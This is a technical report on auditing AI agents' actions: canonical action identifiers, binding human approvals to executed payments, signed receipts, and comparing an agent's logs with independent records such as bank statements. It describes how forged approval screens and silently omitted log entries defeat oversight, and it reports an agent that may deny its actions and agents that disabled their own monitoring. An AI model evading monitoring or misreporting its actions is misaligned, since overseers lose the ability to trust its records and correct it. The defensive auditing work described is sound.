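A and B share three of five words (0.6), and so do B and C, but A and C share only two of six (0.33). By this rule, A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C.

Action A can resemble B, and B can resemble C, without A resembling C. No canonical form can reproduce this pattern, because if A and B have the same digest, and B and C have the same digest, then A and C must too. A designer who uses digests must either merge all three actions or separate at least one pair that looked similar. Graded similarity therefore works for searching a log, but it can't define an action's identity.

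### Exact content against inferred meaning

CAID takes the opposite approach, because Schrock refuses to infer that two actions mean the same thing. CAID's conversion rules are in a file, so an auditor can trace a merging error to a particular rule or an omitted field. The cause would be harder to find in a large parser with an alias table.

Wang argues for inferring meaning because a decision tied to one text doesn't cover another text with the same effect. This is a fair objection to exact matching. Under CAID's rules for tool calls, the browser payment would get no identifier, because a click on element 1582 doesn't name a service, a tool or any arguments. Somebody has to interpret the click, or the auditor is left with a debit with no explanation.

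An investigator can use both methods in turn. A loose comparison helps find records that might describe the same payment, since a wrong match takes only a few minutes to rule out. Before concluding that an approval covers a payment, the investigator should compare the actual amount, currency and account. That way, the investigator can use parsers like CAVA's without relying on their rules for which details matter.

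### Why no program can settle every case

A better parser would reduce both kinds of error but couldn't eliminate them for shell commands. A shell command can run any program, and no method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they have the same effects.

The proof works by showing that such a method would solve a problem known to be unsolvable. Let X be any program that only calculates and has no outside effects. Now write two scripts:

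```
script 1:  run X, then pay invoice 7781
script 2:  pay invoice 7781
```

Both scripts make the same payment if X finishes, but the first script never pays if X runs forever. A method that could always tell whether the scripts have the same effect could therefore always tell whether X finishes. Alan Turing's work of 1936 showed that no program can determine this for every X.

An error-free canonicalizer would be such a method, since one could canonicalize both scripts and compare the digests. So any canonicalizer that accepts arbitrary scripts must sometimes merge different actions, split equivalent ones or decline to answer. Fatmi's workload includes shell commands, so the condition that equivalent actions always share a form and the claim that different ones never do cannot both hold for it. The theorem strictly applies only to computers with unlimited memory, but real computers have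 far too many possible states to check them all.

The result applies to arbitrary programs, so useful tools are still possible for simpler actions. Many common commands are simple enough to recognize, and a computer can compare two payments in microseconds by checking the amount, currency and account. That ease of comparison is a good reason to give agents narrow tools with fixed fields instead of a general shell, at least for payments.

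A canonicalizer needs a way to label a script's effects as unknown. Wang acknowledges that a company's private script can have many effects that its name doesn't reveal, and recommends marking the action as poorly understood until someone reviews the script, writes a parser for it or runs it in isolation. An isolated run helps, but it shows only what the script did that time. A script that checks the date could behave differently the next day.

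### When one vendor's parser defines the action

Anyone who has CAVA's action object and its fingerprint, such as an auditor, can recompute the fingerprint with the public software. A match shows that the object hasn't changed since the parser produced it, but not that the parser interpreted the original event correctly. If the parser misclassified a transfer as a balance inquiry, the object would contain that mistake and the fingerprint would still match.

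Wang calls one version of this danger "parser capture", in which a vendor's parser becomes the only authority on what happened. The proposed remedy is to publish the format, the hashing rules and the verification software while selling the full parsers. Outsiders can then check how the object is turned into a fingerprint, but without the production parser they can't repeat the earlier step of turning the raw event into the object, which involves all the judgment.

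The difficulty is greatest in a dispute. Suppose the bookkeeper's employer and the agent's operator disagree about whether the click on element 1582 was a payment or a request for a quote. If the only classification comes from a parser that the operator bought and configured, the employer cannot check it independently. The parser's vendor may also be reluctant to admit an error, because doing so would cast doubt on its other customers' records.

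When the rules are public, outsiders can repeat a test with their own software. Mih and Sokolov describe an IETF hackathon in Vienna with seven participating parties, where four separately written programs produced identical bytes for the same data. The participants had agreed on the context beforehand, and the result applies only within it. Another format kept its own hashing rules, and the participants linked to its records by reference instead of claiming that its digests matched. The task was also much easier than interpreting a click.

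Parsers also change, and Fatmi notes that a digest stays stable only as long as the canonicalizer does. Yet the decision record in *Faramesh* includes the policy version but not the canonicalizer version. CAVA's object includes a format version, which need not change when a vendor improves the parser. If an update made the parser start treating "deploy" and "release" as different operations, an auditor who ran it on last year's events would get digests that don't match last year's approvals, even though nobody had altered the records.

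An operator who uses such a parser should therefore store the raw event, the canonical object and the exact version of the parser and its alias table. For a browser step, the raw event must include the page. The auditor also needs the right to run that version or a second parser on the same events, and the vendor contract should grant that right before a dispute begins.

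## Binding an approval to the action that is carried out

An auditor with a perfect parser could still learn only that the agent paid invoice 7781, not whether the bookkeeper had approved the payment the bank made. After the bookkeeper approved a sentence on a screen, several programs handled the payment before any money moved, and any of them could have changed it.

### From the screen to the bank

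| Stage | Invoice 7781 | How the next stage can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Text approved | "Pay $4,000.00 to Example Vendor Ltd for invoice 7781?" | The application may have taken the text from the model's summary instead of the call |
| Call proposed | amount_usd 4000, beneficiary vendor@example.com | The framework may add defaults, or the model may rewrite the call after an error |
| Call sent | The same arguments in a web request | A gateway may alter an argument to satisfy a policy, and the payment service picks the account |
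| Effect | 4,000 dollars leave the company's account | |

Most such changes have legitimate causes. For example, if the vendor switches banks between the approval and the payment, the email address stays the same but the money goes to a different account. The bookkeeper can approve the actual account only if the payment service looks it up first and the screen shows it.

Attackers can also forge approval prompts so that the user sees something other than the action that runs. The security company Checkmarx showed this in research cited in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for software that checks agents' actions before they run.

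### What you see is what you sign

Engineers faced this problem with digital signatures long before it arose with AI agents. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen described the principle "what you see is what you sign" in a 1998 article. A signature on a paper contract is on the same sheet as the text. On a computer, one program displays the document and another sends bytes to the signing key, so the signer has to trust that the bytes match the displayed document.

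A smart card without a screen will sign any digest the computer sends it. Hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, have their own screens so that the signer can check the transaction without relying on the computer.

The principle requires the display to be generated from the same bytes that the key signs. It also requires the recipient to interpret those bytes the same way the display does, so the protection can fail if the two parse them differently.

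### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about 1.5 billion dollars because what its signers saw on screen did not match the data they signed. Bybit kept much of its Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. A smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, controlled the wallet. According to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, at least three signers had to approve each transaction, which they did through a website run by the company Safe.

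On February 21, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou said in a livestream two hours after the theft that every signer had seen the correct address and transaction data on a page at Safe's real web address. But the transaction they signed changed the wallet's contract and gave the attackers control of the wallet, which they then emptied.

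CertiK initially blamed the theft on phishing by unknown means. Within days, the security firm Sygnia traced it to malicious code from Safe's own systems and had found no break-in at Bybit, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Safe confirmed this and later gave more detail from an investigation with Google's Mandiant, described in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The attackers had taken over a Safe developer's laptop and stolen session tokens, which keep a user logged in, to bypass the second login check. Safe attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

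The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that the attackers worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice, and that their code affected only certain Bybit wallets. Safe's other customers therefore had no chance to spot the problem first.

Requiring three signatures protects a company against one careless or dishonest signer. It didn't help at Bybit, because all the signers relied on the same website. An expert interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said the signers had approved the transaction without checking its full details on the hardware device. That criticism is fair, but checking works only if the device shows something a person can understand. Hardware wallets often show a digest or a long string of code instead, and approving one of these is called blind signing.

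The signatures were valid, and the blockchain carried out the operation they covered. An auditor who compared only the signed transaction with its effect would have found no discrepancy. The evidence of deception was in the web page, and the altered code disappeared from Safe's site two minutes after the theft, according to *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025). Sygnia used files cached by the Chrome browser to confirm what the code had been.

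Anyone who reopened the page that evening would have seen the clean version. A company whose employees approve agents' payments should therefore save each approval screen as it appeared, preferably where the application's developer can't change it.

### Readable signing

Ethereum developers had been working on readable approvals for years. EIP-712, a standard first proposed in 2017, lets a wallet sign a set of named fields instead of an unexplained digest. The wallet receives the fields with their types, can display them, and hashes them by fixed rules:

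```
signed digest = H(0x19 || 0x01 || domain separator || hash of message)
```

H is Ethereum's usual hash function. The domain separator is a digest of details such as the application's name, the blockchain and the contract. It prevents a signature made for one application from working in another.

EIP-712 makes the outer fields readable, but one of them may contain encoded instructions for a contract, as in Safe's transactions. A wallet can display that field accurately as a string of bytes, and the signer still won't know whether the instructions move money or replace the contract. The standard also leaves each application to prevent a signature from being used twice.

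ERC-7730, which the hardware wallet maker Ledger proposed in 2024, lets wallets display the encoded instructions in readable form. A separate JSON file gives the names of a contract's functions and specifies how to display their arguments. For a digital currency counted in millionths of a dollar, the wallet could then show 4000000000 as "4,000 dollars" and label the transaction a transfer.

Someone has to write that file, and the wallet has to rely on it. A wrong description would mislead every signer who used it, just as a faulty parser misleads every auditor. A contract that attackers had just written would have no trusted description, so the wallet could only warn the signer or refuse to sign. A warning might have prevented the Bybit theft if it had appeared on the hardware device, but the attackers could have removed a warning shown on Safe's website.

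Agents' tool calls are easier to display than Ethereum's encoded instructions, because most arguments already have names and ordinary values. But a readable argument such as `"invoice": "7781"` still doesn't show the approver the amount or recipient, which is the same weakness the encoded instructions have.

### Rebuilding the action before it happens

Readable signing makes it more likely that the bookkeeper signs the intended payment. The payment service must then check that it is about to make that same payment. Schrock has a rule for this in the CAID draft. The executor, the program that causes the effect, must build the record of the action from the operation it is ready to perform. Alternatively, it may check every material field against a trusted database that the agent doesn't control. It then computes the identifier itself:

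```
action = record built from the payment about to be made
stop if the signature on the approval is not valid
stop if CAID(action) differs from the CAID in the approval
pay
```

Suppose a bug changes the amount to 40,000 dollars after the bookkeeper has signed. The agent sends the altered payment with the identifier of the approved one. A service that only compared the agent's identifier with the one in the approval would find them equal and pay the 40,000 dollars. Under Schrock's rule, the service computes an identifier from the altered payment, gets a different digest, and stops. An auditor who later checks the approved identifier against a record of the altered payment would get the error `digest_mismatch`.

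If a service computes the identifier from the request before it looks up the vendor's account, the identifier doesn't cover the account. CAID's payment type requires a digest of the account number, so a service that uses that type has to look up the account first.

A match doesn't show whether the agent has already used the approval, and Schrock leaves that check to other software. A service that skipped it could make the same approved payment repeatedly. The rule wouldn't have protected Bybit either, because the signers' approval did match the operation that followed.

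### Three records and four checks

An auditor can check the trail that Etcheverry and Ives propose after the payment. Its three records (one from before the action, the decision and the receipt) all contain action_ref, which doesn't cover the arguments. The decision also has an identifier of its own:

```
authorization_ref = SHA-256(JCS({action_ref, authorized_scope,
                                 decision_ts, policy_id}))
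```

The last two fields are the time of the decision and the policy it was based on. Whoever signs the decision must be independent of the agent that acts, and must sign before the outcome is final. Another party can't make up for a missing approval by certifying the records later.

The auditor then runs four checks. Here are the results if the amount changes from 4,000 to 40,000 dollars after the first record, and the operator discloses the arguments honestly:

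| Check | What the auditor compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same call | action_ref in the first record and the receipt | Pass |
| Same proposed arguments | original_args_digest and the arguments the agent proposed | Pass |
| Same arguments sent | effective_args_digest in the first record and a digest of the arguments sent | Fail |
| Same decision | authorization_ref in the first record and the receipt | Pass |

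Only the check on the arguments that were sent fails. The check on the decision passes because authorization_ref covers the scope, which might be just "invoice-7781", and not the arguments. The decision check would fail if the agent had acted under a different approval from the one in the first record.

The result depends on when the amount changed. If a framework raised it before writing the first record, the effective_args_digest in that record would cover 40,000 dollars, and all four checks would pass. The auditor would have to notice that the original and effective digests differ and ask why. If the model proposed 40,000 while the application's screen showed 4,000, those two digests would match. The auditor could catch that error only if the trail also included the text the bookkeeper saw, or a signature from the bookkeeper's device over the arguments.

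One of the records is a receipt, so the auditor can complete these checks only after the payment. The checks would explain a loss of 36,000 dollars but wouldn't prevent it, whereas Schrock's rule could stop the payment. An operator has good reason to use both.

An approval can also stop being valid before the agent acts. The bookkeeper might approve a payment on Monday but lose that authority on Tuesday, before the agent pays on Wednesday. Etcheverry and Ives offer optional fields that record when the agent's credentials were last confirmed to be valid and which version of the policy applied when the agent acted. Without them, an auditor can't tell from the receipt whether the permission was still valid on Wednesday.

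### Signed receipts

Errico's AARM specification requires a signed receipt for every action, including those the system refuses. The receipt must contain:

- the tool, operation, parameters and time
- the session's history up to that point
- the person, service account and agent involved, with their permissions
- the decision, the policy behind it and the reason
- the approver's identity, answer and time, if a person had to approve
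- the result or error

The system signs a canonical form of these contents, but Errico doesn't name a canonicalization scheme, so digests from two compliant products may not be comparable.

AARM systems may also modify an action, for example by removing a recipient from an email, before letting it proceed. But the required receipt has only one set of parameters, and it is unclear from the specification whether these are the parameters the agent proposed or those the system sent. An implementer should record both, as Etcheverry and Ives do, and note which set the approver saw.

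The required approval entry doesn't include the text on the screen or the approver's signature. The receipt therefore proves that the AARM system recorded the bookkeeper's consent to a payment, which is weaker evidence than the bookkeeper's own signature on the amount and account. Errico treats the AARM system as trusted and accepts that every guarantee would be undermined if it were compromised.

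In *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, Munoz (2026) splits the evidence into two records. A Permit contains a digest of the request that the system authorized, and a later Closure Record contains a digest of the request it sent. In the running example, the two digests would differ if the amount changed between authorization and sending.

Both digests cover the body of the request but not the address it goes to, so they would still match if a program sent the approved body to a different payment service. Munoz suggests adding a signature over the whole web request, but this is optional and the draft's reference software doesn't add one. An operator who wants to prove where a payment request went should include it.

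### When a click counts as authorization

Many agent applications ask the user to confirm a sensitive action before carrying it out. The Internet-Draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) states that this confirmation isn't authorization by itself and that the agent must not treat it as sufficient. The confirmation must be tied to a grant, a formal permission that an authorization server issues and others can verify.

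The draft builds on OAuth, the standard behind most buttons that let one application use an account at another. In OAuth, an authorization server checks who the user is and what the user allows, then gives the application an access token, which the service checks when it receives a request. If the bookkeeper clicks "Approve" in the agent's window, the payment service has no evidence of the click except the agent's report. An agent controlled by an attacker could report a click that never happened.

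Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the authorization server ask the user for approval directly, for example through a phone notification. This keeps the request off the screen that the agent's software controls. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for such notifications, in which the client starts the exchange, doesn't suit an approval needed halfway through a task.

The position of Kasselman and colleagues has more institutional backing than the identifier drafts. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted their text as the starting point for its own document. Adoption means the group will work on the subject, but it does not imply agreement with every sentence.

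Lombardo, in *Assembly Required*, credits a newer proposal with tackling the problem of approval in mid-task. In Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, the payment service itself asks for the approval:

1. The agent requests the payment, and the service decides that a person must approve it.
2. The service returns a signed description of the payment, which the agent passes on unchanged to the user's client software.
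3. The client checks the signature and sends the description to the authorization server.
4. The authorization server asks the right person and, if the answer is yes, issues a token for that payment.
5. The agent repeats the request with the token, and the service checks that the token covers the payment.

The agent may add its own explanation, but the approver's screen must not rely on it. The authorization server may narrow the permission but not broaden it. In the draft's example of a 5,000-pound payment, the signed description expires after five minutes and the token after two minutes. If the agent changed the amount to 50,000 pounds, the service would have to reject the request.

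The example's description includes the amount, the currency and the name "Example Ltd", but not the recipient's account number. Two companies can have similar names, so a person might approve a payment to the wrong one. The description also includes a transaction number, which the service could link to a full record of the payment, including the account number. That would keep the account fixed after approval, but it would be better to show the account number to the approver too.

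This design guards against a dishonest agent. An attacker who controlled the payment service could still sign a false description, and one who controlled the authorization server's approval page could repeat the Bybit theft. A hardware device with its own screen would make the second attack harder, but the bookkeeper would have one more device to use.

### What strict approvals cost

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls a minute. If a person took ten seconds to consider each of 200 calls, approving a minute of the agent's work would take more than half an hour. Errico cites studies in which such demands led people to approve requests without reading them, or to give up on oversight. Requiring approval for every call can therefore leave a company with validly signed approvals that nobody considered.

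Errico lists batch approval as a topic for research. One method would be to show the bookkeeper a list of thirty payments and have the bookkeeper's device sign a digest of the whole list. Before each payment, the service would check that the payment is on the list and that the agent hasn't already made it. This binds the approval to every amount and account with a single click, but the bookkeeper could easily miss an unusual payment in the list.

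The bookkeeper could instead approve limits, such as payments of up to 5,000 dollars each to known vendors. The service would then also need to track the total, or the agent could make a thousand payments that are each within the limit. The bookkeeper would also be approving payments without seeing them, which may be acceptable for office supplies but is hardly acceptable for payments to a new vendor.

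Legitimate late changes are harder to accommodate. Invoice 7781 might carry a 2% discount for prompt payment, which lowers the amount from $4,000 to $3,920. A payment in euros might have no final dollar amount until the bank converts it. Under CAID, any new amount produces a new identifier, so the bookkeeper has to approve the payment again. Correcting the memo also requires a new approval if the memo is part of the record.

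An approval with a maximum amount would allow the discount, and Rosomakho and colleagues' draft permits this because each type of permission can define what it covers. For most payments, a sensible compromise is to fix the account and currency, cap the amount, and ask again if anything else important changes. The receipt should still record the exact amount paid, so an auditor can see how much of the allowance the agent used.

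Errico recommends refusing an action if nobody answers the approval request in time. This is safe for most payments, but if the bookkeeper is on a flight when a tax payment falls due, the company may owe a penalty. Adding a second approver would help more than loosening the rule.

### What the approver understood

Even if all of these methods work perfectly, the bookkeeper could still approve a fraudulent payment. If a criminal emails a convincing fake invoice and the bookkeeper approves it, the screen, the signature, the tool call and the bank's debit will all refer to the criminal's bank account. Errico's specification does not cover cases where approvers are deceived, for which Errico recommends training, better approval procedures, and dividing duties among several people.

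The screen can help by highlighting what is unusual. "First payment to this account" is more useful to a bookkeeper than a longer part of the account number. That warning should come from the payment service or the company's accounting records, because an agent that has read a fake invoice may repeat the criminal's explanation for the new account.

Records can also show when an approval deserves little weight. If the log records when each question appeared and when it was answered, an auditor can see that the bookkeeper approved forty payments in a minute. The signatures on those approvals would be valid but poor evidence that anyone had looked at the amounts.

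## Checking the agent's log against records it does not write

An auditor can notice forty approvals in a minute only if the log contains all forty, and signatures and hash chains don't ensure that it does. If the operator's software never adds an entry for the payment of invoice 7781, it links the next entry to the one before the payment, and the chain has no gap. This log will still pass every check after the operator signs it and gives the bank a checkpoint.

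Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on real agent runs. A harness is the program that calls tools on a model's behalf, and it usually writes the record of the run. They gave one harness a hash chain over its own record, then made it leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. They also kept a ledger outside the harness, which logged the traffic to and from the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Comparing the ledger with the harness's record exposed all 28 falsehoods.

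Dai and colleagues had planted those falsehoods, but the ledger also exposed an omission that nobody had planned. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 unmodified runs, 19 records lacked tool calls for this reason or because SWE-agent had rejected an argument. The rejected calls had no outside effect, so a list of the agent's actions would be complete without them, but the records gave no sign that anything was missing.

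Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Records that an outsider cannot check are much more common than misleading ones. Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A model from a second company also found none.

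### Claims that records can settle

Before comparing records, an auditor needs to know what the comparison is supposed to establish. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, start from the claims that companies make, such as "a person approves every external email". They call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
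- the actions and the period covered
- the records required, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

Before agreeing to check a statement, an accounting practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test. Settling the criteria and evidence early also stops an operator from choosing the most flattering month after seeing the records.

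For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts:

- CONTRADICTED, if the records establish that an action in scope broke the policy.
- SUPPORTED, if the records establish that the evidence captured every action in scope and that each one complied.
- UNDECIDABLE in all other cases, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

Sometimes the violation is the absence of something, such as an approval. The auditor must then also know that the record where the approval should appear is complete, because otherwise the approval might have been in a part that was lost.

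### One claim about March

Zhao and colleagues apply these verdicts to a teaching example. They ran no agent and invented all the records, so the example illustrates their reasoning but isn't evidence of how well the method works in practice. They haven't tested the method, but they outline a test in which researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records and count the correct verdicts.

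In the case, a firm's agent summarizes documents from one folder and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. An auditable version of this statement is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a grant from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's digest, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. This claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

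The auditor relies on three logs. The agent writes one, the authorization server writes one that lists the grants, and the mail gateway writes the third. Every external email must pass through the gateway, which computes each attachment's digest itself.

| State | Evidence | What settles it, or would | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration | Records of the emails sent | Claim undecidable |
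| B | Email tx-19 is in the agent's log and the gateway's, with a matching grant | The three logs together | Email complied |
| C | Email tx-23 has a confirmation in the chat window but no grant | A complete grant log | Email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | Email tx-31 has no grant reference, and part of the grant log is lost | The lost part of the grant log | Email undecidable |
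| E | The gateway has four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log has three | A record of which program sent the fourth | Fourth email undecidable |

In State A, the configuration lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. An auditor can use the configuration to learn what the agent was able to do, but not what it did in March.

In State B, the best case, the authorization server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and digest. Because the gateway computed the digest from the file it delivered, a different attachment would not have matched. The auditor still has to match every other delivery in March to support the claim.

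In State C, the agent sent a document to a press address after someone clicked a confirmation in its chat window. The agent logged the click, but a confirmation in the agent's own interface isn't a grant, as Kasselman and colleagues also hold. The gateway confirms the delivery, and the grant log has no grant covering it. This one email contradicts the claim about the whole month, though the user may still have wanted to send the document.

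The agent's entry for tx-31, in State D, has no grant reference and no correlation identifier, the shared label that would link it to the other logs. The firm also lost the grant log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the auditor should report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping rather than report a violation.

A gap like that could also invalidate the finding in State C, because the missing grant might have been in the lost hour if that hour came before tx-23. Judging by the email numbers, the loss probably came later, but an auditor would have to check. The auditor would also need to know how long a grant stays valid. If grants last a week, the grant log has to be complete for the week before the email.

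In State E, the agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies, but it lacks the fourth email, which passed through the gateway. The log may have dropped the entry, the agent may have sent the email by another route, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches this email, so the agent broke the policy if it sent it. An email sent by a person would fall outside the claim. Zhao and colleagues therefore want the gateway to record which program sent each email.

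### Why the agent's own log can't support the claim

Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor could not do better with the agent's log alone. In their model, the agent and its team can omit actions from their records but cannot invent them. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the agent's team can't alter those records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

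Now compare two possible histories:

```
History 1: the agent sends a and b, both with grants
           agent's log: a, b

History 2: the agent sends a, b and c, and c has no grant
           agent's log: a, b
```

The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the agent's log is identical in both. A rule that reads only that log must therefore return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" for the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

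This argument implies three conditions, the first of which is coverage. If the agent could have broken the policy without changing any independent record, no sound rule can return "supported".

The second condition concerns authorization. If only the agent's team recorded an approval, the records could be the same even if nobody had given it. The same problem arises if the independent record leaves out a detail that the policy depends on. According to Zhao and colleagues, the minimum audit fields in the IETF working group's draft on agent authorization include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. Logs that met only this minimum couldn't support the firm's claim.

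The third condition is completeness, which is separate from integrity. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints cover only the entries that the agent's team submitted. The team never submitted an entry for email c, so the signatures, hash chains and checkpoints would be the same in both histories.

The proofs are short, and their results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. One assumption is generous, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness invent an entry. An operator would rarely invent a violation against itself, but faulty software could attribute a person's email to the agent, and the auditor would then contradict a true claim. Meeting the conditions also isn't sufficient. For example, a gateway's log doesn't provide coverage if the agent can send mail some other way.

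A claim is easier to contradict than to support, because a single email can contradict it, while support requires evidence about every email. A careless operator and a dishonest one may both receive "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the evidence needed to decide. There is a good case that the operator should, because it chose what to log, and a customer could write that into the contract.

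### Comparing in both directions

For the payment of invoice 7781, the bank's statement provides coverage, because it lists every debit from the account. The auditor has to compare it with the agent's log in both directions:

```
for each debit on the statement:
    find the payment in the agent's log, or report an omission
for each payment in the agent's log:
    find the debit, or report a payment that failed, is late or never happened
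```

Accountants make the same distinction between completeness (every event has a record) and occurrence (every recorded event happened). Some mismatches are harmless. A payment that the agent logs on August 31 may not appear on the statement until September 1, and a service that logs only the requests it allows will have no entries for those it refuses.

Dai and colleagues measured how well a two-way comparison works on agents' records. They altered one detail in each of 115 records and compared each altered record with the outside ledger, without using the original. The comparison found 109 of the alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records, mostly because of one kind of harmless difference. After the researchers added exceptions for such differences, it flagged only one unaltered record. They then froze the rules and ran three of the harnesses with another company's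 model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. An operator can expect to spend time on similar adjustments before the alarms are useful.

Reading the log carefully was a poor substitute for checking it against records the agent does not write. On a similar set of 115 altered records, one language model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, detected 37% of the alterations.

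All of this work involved programming tasks that took at most seven minutes. The ledger also belonged to whoever ran the test environment, so a dishonest operator could rewrite it. To check for that, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. An auditor could ask a provider for the same evidence, which would include the model's request to pay the vendor but not the debit. The auditor would still need the bank's records to confirm the debit.

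### Records from each party

Bank statements record an agent's transactions whether or not anyone audits the agent, but for other actions somebody has to arrange for an outside record. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, the user's software records prompts and approvals, the agent records its actions and any authority it passes on, and the service records what it carried out. Another type of record covers changes in permission, so an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

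The service must record the request it received, not the agent's report of it. If the agent reports a payment of 4,000 dollars but its request was for 40,000, the service's record will show 40,000. Kühlewind and Birkholz apply the same requirement to tools on the agent's own machine, such as the file system. Those records are useful for finding faults, but the operator usually controls the machine, so they aren't independent of the operator.

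The September 2026 version of their draft adds an option that, as they acknowledge, puts more trust in the operator. Each agent may run its own store of audit records and send copies to the store of the agent it is dealing with. In their example of the unwanted business-class ticket, the booking agency would then hold a copy of the records from the user's agent. The user's side couldn't later change those records unnoticed, but neither copy would include an action that the user's agent never recorded.

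The draft allows an agent's host program to record the agent's actions, which is a weakness. To address the risk of collusion, it proposes either an independent recorder or registration in a transparency log. Zhao and colleagues' argument implies that only the independent recorder can help with omissions, because a transparency log can't reveal an entry that nobody submitted.

In July 2026, the IETF declined the session in which Kühlewind wanted to propose a working group, AUDIT, to define common record formats and ways of passing audit information between systems. The request listed six existing groups with overlapping technology, but the public request history includes no reason for the refusal. The September version is still an individual draft that no working group has adopted, and it expires in March 2027 unless renewed.

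Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service the agent calls signs its own record. After handling a request, the service writes a receipt with digests of the input and output, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it, and posts it to a public transparency log. The owner finds the receipts by searching for the digest of the agent's access token. The agent and its operator never hold the service's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt. To match the input digest, the owner must canonicalize the request exactly as the service did.

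Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing in Figuera's tests, and the signed receipt is 467 bytes long. Adoption is a bigger obstacle than this overhead. Figuera wrote in May 2026 that no service had adopted the protocol or had a reason to. A large customer could perhaps give services a reason by requiring receipts in its contracts.

### What nobody can later deny

Security engineers use the word nonrepudiation for the property that a party can't later deny having acted. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, are mainly concerned with fabricated research results, but they also define the property for agents. First, someone decides which actions need a record, such as tool calls or file writes. For each of these, the log must contain an entry that fixes three things:

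- which agent acted
- the inputs and outputs at the time
- the action's place in the order of events

Afterwards, nobody, including the operator, may be able to deny or change any of these without a verifier detecting it and locating the altered entry.

Keita and Homan also require completeness "by construction", meaning that no such action can take effect before the system has committed its log entry. Instructing the agent to log its own actions doesn't qualify, because a bug could skip the entry. If it works, this rule would make omissions impossible, which is clearly better than looking for them afterwards, as Zhao and colleagues do.

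Keita and Homan's software, K-Veritas, intercepts each chosen action where the agent calls its tools and has an outside service sign the log, though the service sees only digests of it. In discussing research results, Keita and Homan concede that software alone can't withstand someone who controls the operating system. An agent's operator usually has that control, and could also give the agent a way to act that bypasses the interception. A sensible auditor would therefore still ask for records from outside the operator's control, such as bank statements.

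A log entry written before a payment can't contain the bank's response. The software has to add the result later, and if it crashes before then, only the bank can confirm whether the money moved.

Other papers make weaker claims. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) says that an agent can't deny a logged action, as long as nobody has stolen the organization's signing key. That guarantee would cover the three logged emails in State E but not the unlogged fourth. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each organization sign the record of what its own agents did, and adds that a signature commits the organization to the record's accuracy without proving that the action happened.

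*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates proof that a key's holder made a signature from proof that a person understood and intended the particular effect. Signatures can provide the first, but proving understanding and intent is an open problem that more cryptography can't solve, because a model's reasoning comes between what the person approved and what the agent does.

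### The agent's own account

After paying invoice 7781, the agent might write "I've paid the vendor 4,000 dollars." This sentence is another representation of the payment, like the approval screen or the tool call, and an auditor should compare it with the others. Copying the sentence into a signed log doesn't make it independent evidence of the payment.

An agent's account can be false even when the model accurately reports what it read. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the output of failing software tests to show passes before it reached the model or the harness's record. The part of the ledger that recorded model traffic therefore also contained the false result. The other part logged each program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where tests had failed.

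An agent may also deny something it did. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one did so in a case OpenAI disclosed in October 2026.

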